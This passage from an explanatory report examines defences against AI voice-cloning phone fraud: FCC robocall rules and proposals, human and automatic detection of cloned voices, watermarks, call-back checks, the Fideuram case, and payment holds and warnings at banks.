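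The 99% figure is uncertain because it depends on how campaigns are counted. In 2024, eight of the 1,621 campaigns active at the Observatory matched ones in the FTC's data. The researchers' software had sorted the Observatory's earlier FTC-related calls into 1,925 campaigns, and by that count well under 1% survived. But the same activity makes up 101 campaigns in the FTC's data. If the eight survivors belonged to eight different ones, about 8% survived. The commercial honeypot, RRAPTOR, picked up 94 matching campaigns in 2024, but it had no recordings from before the actions to compare them with.

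A campaign can also stop while the gang behind it carries on. The researchers identified each campaign by its message, so a gang that switched to a completely new script would seem to have given up. This problem will probably get worse because speech models make new recordings very cheap.

#### Would the campaigns have ended anyway?

Some campaigns would have ended without enforcement, and the 99% figure doesn't separate them from the campaigns that enforcement stopped. The FTC's data covers calls up to October 2023, and the researchers looked for surviving campaigns in honeypot recordings from the first five months of 2024. Suppose that half of all campaigns end by themselves every six months. Without enforcement, only 6% of the campaigns that the FTC traced two years before the researchers looked would still have been running, so the disappearance of nearly all of them would prove little.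 But 71% of those traced three months before would still have been running, so their disappearance would be strong evidence that enforcement worked.

The named campaigns had typically lasted more than a year before the FTC's first traced call, so they probably weren't the kind that vanish within weeks. This makes it more likely that the FTC's actions had some effect. A proper test would compare the named campaigns with others of the same age and size that the FTC had not acted against.

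Some gangs had prepared for enforcement. The FTC campaigns at the Observatory used an average of 1.62 companies to get their calls onto the network, but one campaign, which threatened to cut off people's electricity, used ten. If one of those companies had stopped carrying its calls, it would still have had nine others. The spam sellers who moved to another bank after a complaint also had alternatives, though a new carrier may be easier to find than a new bank.

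### The FCC's proposals of May 2026

In May 2026 the FCC proposed replacing the flexible duty to check upstream providers with specific requirements. It argued that the worst carriers are few and easy to identify. ZipDX had analysed illegal calls and told the FCC that 25 companies accounted for 80% of them, and 45 for 90%. The FCC also considers it more practical to check carriers than callers, because there are far fewer carriers. The database listed 10,872 companies in April 2026, while Americans had 471 million telephone connections at the last count.

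Each company would have to do five things:

1. Collect information from the upstream provider, including its owners, a real business address, any recent investigations and whether another company has refused to serve it.
2. Check that the provider complies with certain FCC rules, including the database requirements.
3. Verify the information.
4. Monitor the provider.
5. Refuse or end service if the provider is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls.

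Companies would make these checks before signing or renewing a contract, and whenever they learned of a possible problem. The FCC would also remove the words "high volume" from the existing duty, so that it covered every illegal call. This change matters for voice-cloning scams, because a gang that calls a few selected relatives may never make a high volume of calls.

Other proposals address weaknesses in the signatures. The FCC would write the criteria for grades A, B and C into its own rules, repeal extensions that let some companies delay signing, and require the company that directly serves the caller to choose the grade. Companies would also have to block unsigned internet calls at every point along the route, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Intermediate companies would have to sign any unsigned calls that reached them through older equipment, even though they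 may know nothing about the caller.

#### Arguments over the proposals

The FCC expects the changes to make carriers that profit from illegal calls spend more to look legitimate, and to make other companies more likely to catch them. As in the earlier example of a fraud gang's profits, this may reduce losses only if banks also stop payments.

Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, doubts that the companies that put calls onto the network will check their customers properly, because they earn more when they carry more calls. The same conflict of interest affects checks on other carriers. The FCC accepts that the prospect of revenue deters some companies from even basic checks, but says specific duties would make it easier to punish those companies. The American Bankers Association supports the proposals. The National Consumer Law Center had earlier urged the FCC to concentrate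 on making companies block calls of unknown legality.

Stricter rules would also burden honest companies. *FCC's KYUP FNPRM Signals a Further Shift Toward Prescriptive Robocall Compliance Obligations* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that companies would need structured, documented procedures for vetting partners and monitoring traffic. A small rural company might find this expensive even if it had never carried a fraudulent call.

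Privacy is another objection. The carriers would have to hold copies of identity documents for other companies' owners and managers, and the FCC acknowledges that collecting sensitive data without safeguards could create new risks. A separate FCC consultation, from April 2026, concerns identity checks on ordinary telephone customers, which could affect many more people, including someone who needs a telephone line that a violent former partner can't trace. In August, 16 groups warned that the FCC's robocall plan would undermine privacy, according to Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC's New 'Robocall Plan' Is Really About Dramatically Undermining Privacy* (2026). Techdirt also doubts that the plan would stop robocalls, because the government doesn't hold big companies accountable or collect its fines.

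#### Have the proposals become rules?

The FCC does not appear to have adopted the May proposals. In September 2026, 49 attorneys general were still urging it to impose the five duties, require more frequent monitoring and set base penalties. The robocall rules that the FCC adopted on 19 November concern access to telephone numbers instead.

Adopting the rules wouldn't bring immediate results either. The FCC proposed that the new checks take effect at least 12 months after publication, and that companies then get another six months to review the providers they already deal with. If it published final rules in January 2027, that review could run until July 2028 or later.

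A public scorecard might put pressure on companies sooner. *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC asked for comments in September on rating telephone companies by how well they protect people from illegal robocalls. The grandmother could use the ratings to choose her own telephone company, but she can't choose which carrier brings a fraudster's calls into the network.

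### Blocking foreign calls that show domestic numbers

Finland, the UK, Singapore and Australia block certain calls that arrive from abroad showing a domestic number. The company that brings the call into the country can check for this without a signature or help from the country where the call began. This check would stop an overseas gang from displaying the grandson's number if the gang's calls came in by the ordinary international route.

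The difficulty is letting genuine calls through. Landlines don't travel, so blocking calls from abroad that show a domestic landline number mainly affects businesses with call centres abroad, which can arrange another route. Mobile numbers are harder because people take their phones abroad. If the grandson rings from a holiday in Spain, his call may also arrive from abroad with a domestic number. To distinguish him from a fraudster, the company at the border must check with his mobile operator, before the call connects, whether his phone is abroad.

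The United States has a further problem because it shares the country code +1 with Canada and several Caribbean countries. A call from abroad with a +1 number may be a genuine call from Toronto.

A regulator should judge the rule by comparing fraud losses before and after it takes effect, including losses from foreign numbers and messaging apps. It would also have to separate the rule's effect from that of any bank checks introduced in the same period. The number of calls blocked is a less reliable measure, because it can rise when a gang's software keeps redialling. It also misses displacement, the movement of fraud to a method the rule doesn't cover.

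### How fraudsters can get round these controls

A gang abroad can avoid a block at the border by making its calls through SIM boxes, also called SIM farms, which sit inside the country and use real mobile numbers. The mobile operator that supplied the SIM cards is best placed to notice, for example when dozens of cards stay in one building and never receive a call. The gang can spread the cards across several buildings and operators to avoid this, but that costs more.

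Renting a number is simpler. The FCC's November 2026 rules require internet telephone companies to provide new national-security certifications before they can get American numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). In the same vote, the FCC barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to those numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

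A fraudster doesn't need direct access to phone numbers, because companies resell them. Nelson Mullins' *FCC Download Monthly Updates April 2026* (2026) describes a separate FCC proposal that covers how companies use, report and resell numbers. Tighter rules on resale would make numbers harder to get, but a fraudster could still rent one through an accomplice with genuine documents.

Calls between users of a messaging app don't go through the telephone network. The FCC's signing and database rules cover services that connect to that network and use its numbers. If a fraudster calls the grandmother from one WhatsApp account to another, her telephone company carries only encrypted internet data and has no call to trace or block. Stricter telephone rules may therefore push some fraud onto apps.

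A gang that uses software to hold its conversations can make far more calls, so monitoring on the telephone network is more likely to detect it.

### What the 2024 ruling on AI voices changed

In February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice and bans most robocalls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. So a caller who displays a genuine number can still break the law by using a cloned voice without the recipient's consent.

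The ruling made little difference to calls like the Biden one, which played a recording and so already used a prerecorded voice. It matters more when software generates each reply during the call. A company might otherwise have argued that such a voice was neither prerecorded nor artificial, because it responded like a live person.

The FCC was interpreting an existing law, and the ruling gave telephone companies no new way to detect a cloned voice. The ruling is most useful against callers that investigators can identify and that want to stay in business, such as telemarketers and political consultants. A rule about consent is unlikely to deter a fraudster who tells a grandmother that her grandson is in jail, since the fraud is already a more serious crime.

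The consent rule may also weaken. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, to let political groups use artificial or prerecorded voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the group expected the change to help campaigns reach more voters, including in other languages, and thought the existing rules restricted free speech. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy organisation, warned that campaigns would use the technology to deceive voters. Some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but investigators would have to show that a call broke one of them, whereas now a lack of consent can be enough.

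## Verifying a speaker when a familiar voice proves nothing

Some calls that use cloned voices will get past the telephone companies, and the people who answer will have to decide who is speaking. People have long treated a familiar voice as good evidence of a caller's identity. Recent experiments show how much weaker that evidence has become, and software that detects synthetic speech only partly makes up for this.

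### How often clones fool listeners

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, the commercial service behind the fake Biden call. They made each clone from the speaker's answers to two prompts, then had it say things the speaker had also recorded. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial.

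Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question in *VIPBench*, using voice clones from Cartesia, another commercial service, and interviews with 100 public figures. The table shows how often listeners in each study answered "same person".

| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
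| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Listeners matched the clone with the real speaker 59% of the time, which is less reassuring than it looks because they matched two real clips of the same person only 69% of the time. They often failed to match the real clips because voices change from one interview to the next. The speakers in the earlier study had recorded all their clips for a single project, which probably made them easier to match.

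Neither experiment put listeners in the grandmother's position. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't identify the speaker, whereas she has known her grandson's voice for years. Her familiarity with it might help her notice a flaw or lead her to excuse one, especially if the caller is crying on a bad line.

Judging whether a single voice is real or artificial is harder. Another 300 of Barrington and colleagues' listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have scored 50%. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 such judgments from an online game covering 138 speech generators, and compares them with results from a similar game in 2021. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, slightly below the 72.9% in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%.

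Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust genuine speech. They may be right, but the new game also used collections of real recordings that did not exist in 2021, and some of these may sound stranger. The steady result for fakes is less reassuring than it seems, because many of them came from older kinds of generator. Players recognised only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services and 65.9% of those from generators built on language models, the design that Voxtral TTS uses. The second group includes open models such as Chatterbox, so a fraudster loses little by using a free model.

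Fake voices may be even harder to recognize in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and on average did worse than chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current generators can imitate. People in all these tests were also listening for fakes, which someone answering the phone at home usually isn't doing.

Practice helps a little at best. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the right answer after every clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, but many players had quit by then. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying the fakes. A bank that teaches customers to listen for a robotic tone may therefore do harm,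 because customers who don't hear one will feel surer that the call is genuine.

### Automatic detectors

A detector scores each recording for how likely it is to be synthetic, and whoever runs the detector sets the threshold above which a recording is flagged. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer synthetic voices (false negatives) but flags more real ones (false positives).

Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes passed as genuine equals the share of genuine recordings flagged as fake. This makes detectors look better than they would be in use, because nobody can find that threshold without knowing which recordings are fake. In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach tested detectors with thresholds fixed in advance, as a bank would have to do. With the threshold at 50%, three detectors passed as genuine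 all 1,470 recordings in a collection taken mostly from Instagram, including 967 fakes.

#### New generators

Detectors learn the flaws of the generators they are trained on, so they can fail on fakes from newer ones. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) recount in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that a standard measure of accuracy fell by about half when researchers tried open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024.

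Commercial detectors have improved quickly since then. The testing company Podonos runs a benchmark of 4,524 short English clips, half of them real and half from about 25 generators, and keeps the answers secret. Two systems reached 95% accuracy in May 2026, and 13 of 28 did so in October. Most free detectors remained useless, with nine of the 11 downloadable ones scoring between 48% and 63%. These are some of the commercial results from October:

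| Detector | Real speech flagged | Synthetic speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |

Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, whose product ranked first, although Podonos did the scoring. Vendors see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so some poor results may be missing. The test was also easier than a telephone call because its real speech came from three public collections of clean recordings, which a vendor could have used to train its detector. Podonos has made telephone-quality versions of the clips but had published no results for them by October.

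#### Telephone audio

An ordinary telephone line removes the highest frequencies in a voice, which contain some of the traces that generators leave. In *SONAR* (2025), one detector's equal error rate rose from about 6% to nearly 50%, about the same as guessing, as the researchers reduced the audio from 16,000 samples a second to 4,000. Traditional telephone audio falls between those rates, at 8,000 samples a second.

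Internet calls alter the sound in other ways, for example by suppressing background noise. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) played real and synthetic speech through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other services. A detector trained on clean copies of similar speech had an equal error rate of 5.4% on clean audio and 13.8% after transmission. Training it on matched clean and transmitted copies lowered the rate after transmission to 6.8%. Detectors trained on eight existing datasets had error rates of 34% to 49% on the transmitted speech. Their error rates were almost as high on the clean copies, so most of their errors came from unfamiliar material rather than the call.

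The test closest to a real fraud comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 people telephone a staged bank call centre and act out honest and fraudulent conversations, using voice generators of their own choice for the frauds. The researchers had trained their detectors partly on speech sent through real phones. When set to flag 1% of genuine speech, the best detector overall caught 88.2% of the synthetic voices fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. A detector this accurate is useful, but how useful depends on the share of calls that are fraudulent.

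### Why rare clones cause so many false alarms

Suppose that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a telephone company screens every call with a detector that catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real voices. A million calls would include 100 clones, and the detector would catch 95. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 calls, which is 9,999 false alarms, or about 105 for each clone caught. In general:

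false alarms per clone caught = (false-positive rate × share of real calls) ÷ (share of clones caught × share of cloned calls)

If the grandmother receives five calls a day, she will get a false warning about every 20 days and a call using a cloned voice about once every five and a half years. She will probably have learned to ignore the warnings before the cloned call comes.

The detector becomes much more useful when it is run on a narrower set of calls. A bank might run it only when a caller asks to move a large sum to a new account. If one such call in 100 uses a cloned voice, the same detector raises about one false alarm for each clone it catches, and staff can check both.

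| Detector | False alarms per clone caught, if 1 call in 10,000 is cloned | If 1 call in 100 is cloned |
|---|---|---|
| Example above (catches 95%, flags 1% of real voices) | 105 | 1.0 |
| Microsoft's, with loudspeaker playback (76.3%, 1%) | 131 | 1.3 |
| Pindrop's, on studio speech (96.3%, 6.2%) | 644 | 6.4 |
| ARCAS, on studio speech (about 100%, 0.1%) | 10 | 0.1 |

Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than catching more clones. Raising the example detector's catch rate from 95% to 100% would only reduce false alarms from 105 to 100 per clone caught, while cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce them to about 11. If ARCAS performed as well on telephone calls as on studio speech, screening every call would start to look practical.

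Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag some honest callers, such as someone with ALS who speaks through a clone of their own voice, and it would miss a fraudster who mimics a voice without software. A bank is also better placed to use a detector than a grandmother's family is, but the bank can't screen the call in which a fake "grandson" asks her for money, because that call doesn't go through the bank.

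### Watermarks

A watermark avoids some of these problems because a matching program looks for the mark instead of guessing from flaws in the speech. If the mark is distinctive enough, real speech will almost never contain it by chance, so false alarms can be very rare.

Watermarking cloned speech works only if the generator adds the mark and the user can't remove it. A company that runs a cloning model on its own servers can mark everything the model produces, but a fraudster with a downloaded model can often turn the mark off, as Kyutai recognised, or choose a model that never had one. Telephone compression may also damage the mark.

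Suppose that 30% of the clones used in fraud came from services that add a watermark, and that every mark survived the call. Checking for watermarks would still miss the other 70%, including nearly all the clones made with open models. A bank that found a mark would know the voice was synthetic, but the absence of one is almost no evidence that a voice is genuine, so neither the bank nor the grandmother should trust a voice because it is unmarked. Watermarks are more useful to investigators, who could trace a marked recording to the service that made it and ask which customer was responsible.

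### The case against voiceprint login

Some banks have let customers identify themselves by voice. The bank's software turns a recording of the customer into a voiceprint, a list of numbers much like the speaker embedding that some cloning models use. When someone calls, the software makes a second voiceprint from the caller's voice and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough.

Cloning models are built to produce this similarity. Tang and Groh argue that a system trained only to tell speakers apart would probably accept clones as the customer, including some that a human listener would reject. They suggest also training the software on listeners' judgments so it could flag those clones. This would help, but listeners in their study accepted clones in 59% of their answers, and the best of the 11 models they tested accounted for only 61% of the predictable variation in listeners' judgments.

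A customer can't change her voice the way she can change a leaked password, so the safest course for a bank is to stop accepting a voice as sufficient proof of identity. It could still treat a mismatch as a reason for further questions, since a fraudster who hasn't cloned the customer's voice would fail the test. Retiring voice login would make access harder for people who struggle with passwords or apps, and a bank would need to offer them an alternative, such as a card reader or a visit to a branch.

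### Checks that don't depend on the voice

The alternative is to ask for evidence that a perfect clone would not supply. Four common checks do this in different ways.

| Check | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ringing back on a number the family already had | Whoever holds the grandson's phone confirms the story | The caller says the phone is lost, or has taken over the number |
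| Confirmation in a banking app | The bank is really on the line, or the caller has the customer's phone | The fraudster talks the customer into approving the prompt |
| A second approver | Another person has examined the payment | The second person relies on what the first was told |
| A family code word | The caller knows a secret | The grandmother forgets to ask, or someone has revealed the word |

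Ringing back is the best general check for a family. It works even if the caller has spoofed the grandson's number, because the grandmother's call goes to his real phone. She must use a number she already has, not one the caller gives her. If the caller says he has lost his phone, she can ring the grandson's parents.

App confirmation suits calls between a bank and its customer. When a caller claims to be from the bank, the customer can open the app and see whether the bank is calling her. When a caller claims to be the customer, the bank can send a prompt to her phone. Neither check helps with the grandson's call, because the grandmother makes that payment herself and will truthfully confirm her identity in the app.

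A code word needs no special technology and works on any phone or messaging app, but people have to agree on it in advance and remember it in a crisis. A fraudulent caller may try to learn the word by asking for it, so only the person who answers the call should ask. A question about a shared memory can replace the code word if nobody has posted the answer online.

These checks also avoid most of the false-alarm problem. The grandmother doesn't have to decide whether a voice sounds suspicious, because the rule applies to every urgent request for money, and she probably gets few of those. The check delays an honest grandson by a few minutes.

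The weak point of call-back checks is that people may not use them. If 1,000 grandmothers receive convincing fake calls from a grandson, 40% ring him back and 80% of those get an answer, the check protects 320 of them. Reminding more people to ring back would raise that figure, as would having banks hold payments long enough for the grandson to answer.

### The Fideuram fraud

Organisations can require such checks, but a fraud at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, shows how easily a fraudster can imitate one. The fraudsters took €95 million, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The account comes from two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

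In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Someone then phoned Molesini, using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a well-known law firm, and confirmed the request. The fraudsters also sent e-mails, as Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports. Molesini believed the request and told his finance department to arrange transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

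Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which helped to recover about €53 million. Some €36 million is still missing after passing through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrency. (The published figures leave about €6 million unexplained.)

Molesini had received what looked like independent confirmation from a different person through a different channel, but the fraudsters had chosen both channels. A second channel helps only if the person checking chooses it, for instance by calling Messina on a number the two already used.

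Confirming that the order came from the chairman would not have helped the finance department either, because he really had given it. A second approver would have had to contact Messina or the law firm separately and ask about the transaction. Reuters' sources did not describe Fideuram's approval rules, so it is unclear whether someone skipped this check or the bank had never required it. Such a rule has to apply to the chairman too, because junior staff may hesitate to question an urgent order from a senior executive.

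## Slowing and checking payments

If the grandmother believes the caller, she opens her banking app. Her bank can see, without hearing the call, that she is about to send an unusual sum to an account she has never paid. Neither fact depends on how the fraudster produced the voice, so better voice models don't make payment checks obsolete.

Ordinary login security won't stop the grandmother. The OECD cites European findings that fraud is less common among payments verified with strong authentication, such as a password plus a code on the customer's phone. But she is the real customer and would pass any such test, so her bank has to add friction, meaning delay, cost or checking that makes an action harder without forbidding it.

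### Matching the name to the account

British banks used to send transfers by account number and sort code, ignoring the name the payer typed. Confirmation of Payee compares that name with the one on the receiving account and shows the payer the result before they pay. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), in August 2019 the regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the check. In 2022 it gave about 400 more firms until October 2023 or October 2024 to do the same. Credit Connect's *Anti-fraud confirmation of payee tool expanded to hundreds of more firms* reports more than 2.5 billion checks since 2020.

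To estimate the effect, the regulator compared firms that had introduced the check with firms that had not. It looked at scams in which the victim thinks she is paying someone else, such as her bank or her employer's supplier. These scams made up about half of APP losses in 2021.

| Period, starting in the third quarter of 2020 | Effect on value of scams | Effect on number of scams |
|---|---|---|
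| To third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| To fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| To first quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| To second quarter of 2022 | None discernible | None discernible |

The benefit had apparently vanished within two years. Payment firms told the regulator that fraudsters had learned to persuade customers to pay despite the check. Even the early figures may be too favourable, because some fraud moved to firms that didn't use the check. Those firms handled less than 5% of the value of Faster Payments but received 15% to 20% of the value of these scams. If a gang moved its mule accounts to such a firm, the comparison would show a benefit from the check even though victims lost just as much.

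Extending the check to more banks removes that way around it. One company told the regulator that fraud fell by more than three quarters in a European country where nearly every bank had the check, though the regulator cautioned that this might overstate what Britain could expect. The benefit was clearer for honest mistakes. The value of payments accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35% in the check's first full year at the large banks.

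A fraudster can get round the check by giving the grandmother the mule's real name. He might say that the account belongs to his lawyer. The app will then report a match, which may reassure her.

### Scoring and warnings

Banks also use software to score each payment for risk. The score can depend on the amount, the stated reason, whether the payee is new and what the bank knows about the receiving account. Banks use the score to decide which customers see a warning and which payments staff examine.

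Without a score, a bank would have to warn everyone or no one. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for the British regulator, argues that people who see a warning on every routine payment get used to dismissing the warnings. In a survey that Finextra reported, only a third of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

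*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports an experiment testing different warnings, completed by 8,958 people from a nationally representative British sample. Each participant used a mock banking app to respond to three payment requests: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop for sale on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants earned money for paying honest requests and lost money if they paid the fraudulent one.

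The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of the app. Some versions added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Others asked about the payment and showed warnings mainly when it looked risky. These are the results for five of the eight versions.

| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Honest payments completed |
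|---|---|---|
| Usual warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Usual warnings, plus buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Usual warnings, plus buttons and text about losing money | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted warnings | No significant change | 65% |
| Targeted warnings, plus buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons accounted for most of the reduction in fraud. Targeting the warnings didn't reduce fraud by itself, but it spared honest payments and made the buttons more effective. Adding text about losing money to the usual warnings reduced fraud only from 22% to 18%. The text stopped working when the fraudulent request came third, but the buttons still worked.

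A bank shouldn't expect the same results from real customers. The best version cut honest payments from 57% to 50%, a relative fall of 12%. The same fall across a million honest payments by real customers would stop about 120,000 of them. The real number would surely be much lower, because Akesson and colleagues had told participants that some requests might be fraudulent, and a third of the requests were, so participants had more reason to cancel than someone paying her own builder.

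Warnings may also work less well if they are split between two apps. Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021) gives preliminary results for 1,478 people who started payments in a separate app and approved them in their bank's app. When the bank's app showed both the name check and the scam warnings, 20% made the fraudulent payment. When the first app showed the name check and the bank's app showed the warnings, 26% did. Showing both in the first app made no significant difference.

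#### When the fraudster is still on the line

Nobody was talking to the participants while they decided, whereas a real fraudster can tell the grandmother that a warning will appear, that everyone sees it, and that her grandson will spend the night in jail if she stops. The grandson's story, like the fake tax demand, relies on fear. The text about losing money did nothing against the tax demand, perhaps because people who feared legal trouble weren't thinking about the money.

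In *Mental States*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 Chinese fraud victims aged 18 to 25 about what they were thinking during the fraud. Some had kept going after other people told them it was a scam, and had looked for evidence that they themselves were right. One victim, who had already lost a lot of money, said they had to believe the fraudster even though they sometimes suspected a lie. Wen and colleagues argue that a pop-up has little influence compared with someone the victim has come to trust. They used the interviews to design new warnings and report that, in a live test, these persuaded more people to stop. Two of the researchers worked for Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay.

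Banks can also use warnings to blame the victim. Which?, the British consumer organisation, heard from people whose banks had refused them refunds purely because they had "ignored fraud warnings". One person lost almost £33,000 in 2019 after answering a text that seemed to come from Lloyds Bank's usual number. A customer who thinks she is following her bank's instructions has little reason to heed a warning that seems to contradict them. In New Zealand, the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Clear scam warnings meant bank not liable for fraud loss* (2026) describes a couple who lost $16,700 after their bank had sent text warnings. They said they hadn't authorised the payment, but the scheme decided the bank didn't have to cover the loss.

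Evidence from real payments is encouraging but hard to interpret. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, quotes a National Australia Bank investigator as saying that customers abandoned more than $195 million of payments after real-time alerts in the six months to March 2025. Some of those payments were probably legitimate, and some victims may have paid another way. A randomised trial would give clearer evidence. Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams*, registered one on a large Chinese payment platform, with about 30,000 users for each of five measures, including personalised warnings and a 15-minute wait. They have posted no results. Such trials need to be very large because scams are rare. If one payment in 10,000 is a scam, 30,000 ordinary payments would include only about three, so Li and Meng planned to include users whose payments had already triggered an alarm.

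### A call from the bank

Unlike a pop-up, a member of staff on the phone can ask another question when an answer sounds wrong. If the grandmother says the money is for a new boiler, the staff member can ask who is fitting it and when she last saw them. A fraudster may have rehearsed the boiler story with her, but probably not every detail. Staff can also ask her to end any other call and ring her grandson while the payment is on hold.

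Nobody seems to have measured this benefit in a controlled test. In the Finextra survey, 73% of British adults doubted that making customers call their bank would work, but that is only an opinion. Calls take a lot of staff time. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 calls would take 250 hours. Customers would also have to confirm in their app that the bank is really calling.

### Holding the payment

A hold gives staff time to call and the customer time to calm down. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This power's effect is hard to isolate because a rule requiring banks to refund scam victims took effect three weeks earlier and also gave them a reason to stop more payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British regulator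 commissioned, quotes one firm that held more payments after the refund rule but gradually resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones.

#### How many payments should a bank hold?

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are scams. That is close to the rate for all payment fraud in Ireland in 2025, which was about one payment in 10,000, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). If the bank holds the 1,000 payments with the highest risk scores and 60 of them are scams, it stops 60% of the scams and delays 940 honest payments.

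As with a voice detector, the bank can move the threshold to trade missed scams against false alarms.

| Threshold | Payments held | Scams caught | Honest payments delayed | Honest delays per scam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter | 200 | 35 | 165 | 4.7 |
| Original | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 15.7 |
| Looser | 10,000 | 85 | 9,915 | 117 |

Each step down the table catches another 25 scams, but the first step delays 775 more honest payments and the second delays 8,975 more. If the average scam takes £2,000, each step saves £50,000. The first is worthwhile if delaying an honest payment costs the customer and bank less than about £65 on average, and the second only if it costs them less than about £5.60. A delay may cost almost nothing when a family is sending a birthday present, but it could cost thousands of pounds when someone is about to lose a house purchase, so a bank might use different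 thresholds for different payments.

The table also assumes that every victim changes her mind during the hold. If a quarter insist on paying, the original threshold prevents 45 losses instead of 60 and still delays the same number of honest payments.

#### Waiting periods and limits for everyone

A bank can also slow payments without deciding which ones look suspicious. At DBS, a large Singaporean bank, a new payee or a higher transfer limit takes effect only after 12 hours, and the bank sends alerts in the meantime, according to Fintech News Singapore. DBS designed the delay mainly to let customers catch a thief who has got into their account, but the delay would also give the grandmother time to reach her grandson. It also holds up legitimate payments to new payees, such as a customer's first payment to a plumber.

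Brazil instead limits how much people can transfer at night. On Pix, the country's instant-payment system, individuals can by default send each other no more than 1,000 reais between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., and they must wait at least a day for a higher limit. The central bank introduced the limit in 2021, after a wave of kidnappings in which criminals forced people to transfer money at night. The limit also restricts how much phone fraudsters can take overnight, but they can avoid it by calling during the day.

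#### Overruling the victim

Some victims insist on paying even after every warning, call and delay. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict such a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit for up to 30 days if officers reasonably believe that the person is about to pay a fraudster. Police can renew an order, and the person can still ask for money to live on. The government describes these orders as a last resort. An order works only if a relative or the bank alerts the police before the money has gone.

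### The receiving account

Once the money leaves the grandmother's bank, the receiving bank has the next chance to stop it. It may notice that a student's account, which usually holds £50, has just received £8,000 and is about to send it all on. The fraudster can't hide this pattern by coaching the victim.

Banks told Frontier Economics that they had started to monitor incoming payments more closely, freeze suspected mule accounts and check new applicants more strictly. Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam (2026) write in *Authorised Payment Fraud*, a guide from the British research institute RUSI, that many countries use shared databases of known fraudsters, as Nigeria does, or are discussing them. These databases stop someone caught by one bank from moving to another, but they can also lead other banks to turn away an innocent person who was listed by mistake.

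#### Freezing the money after a report

The sooner a victim reports a fraudulent payment, the more of it the bank can recover. Suppose a victim sends £2,000 to a gang, which moves half of what remains in the receiving account every ten minutes. After half an hour there is £250 left to freeze, and after an hour about £31.

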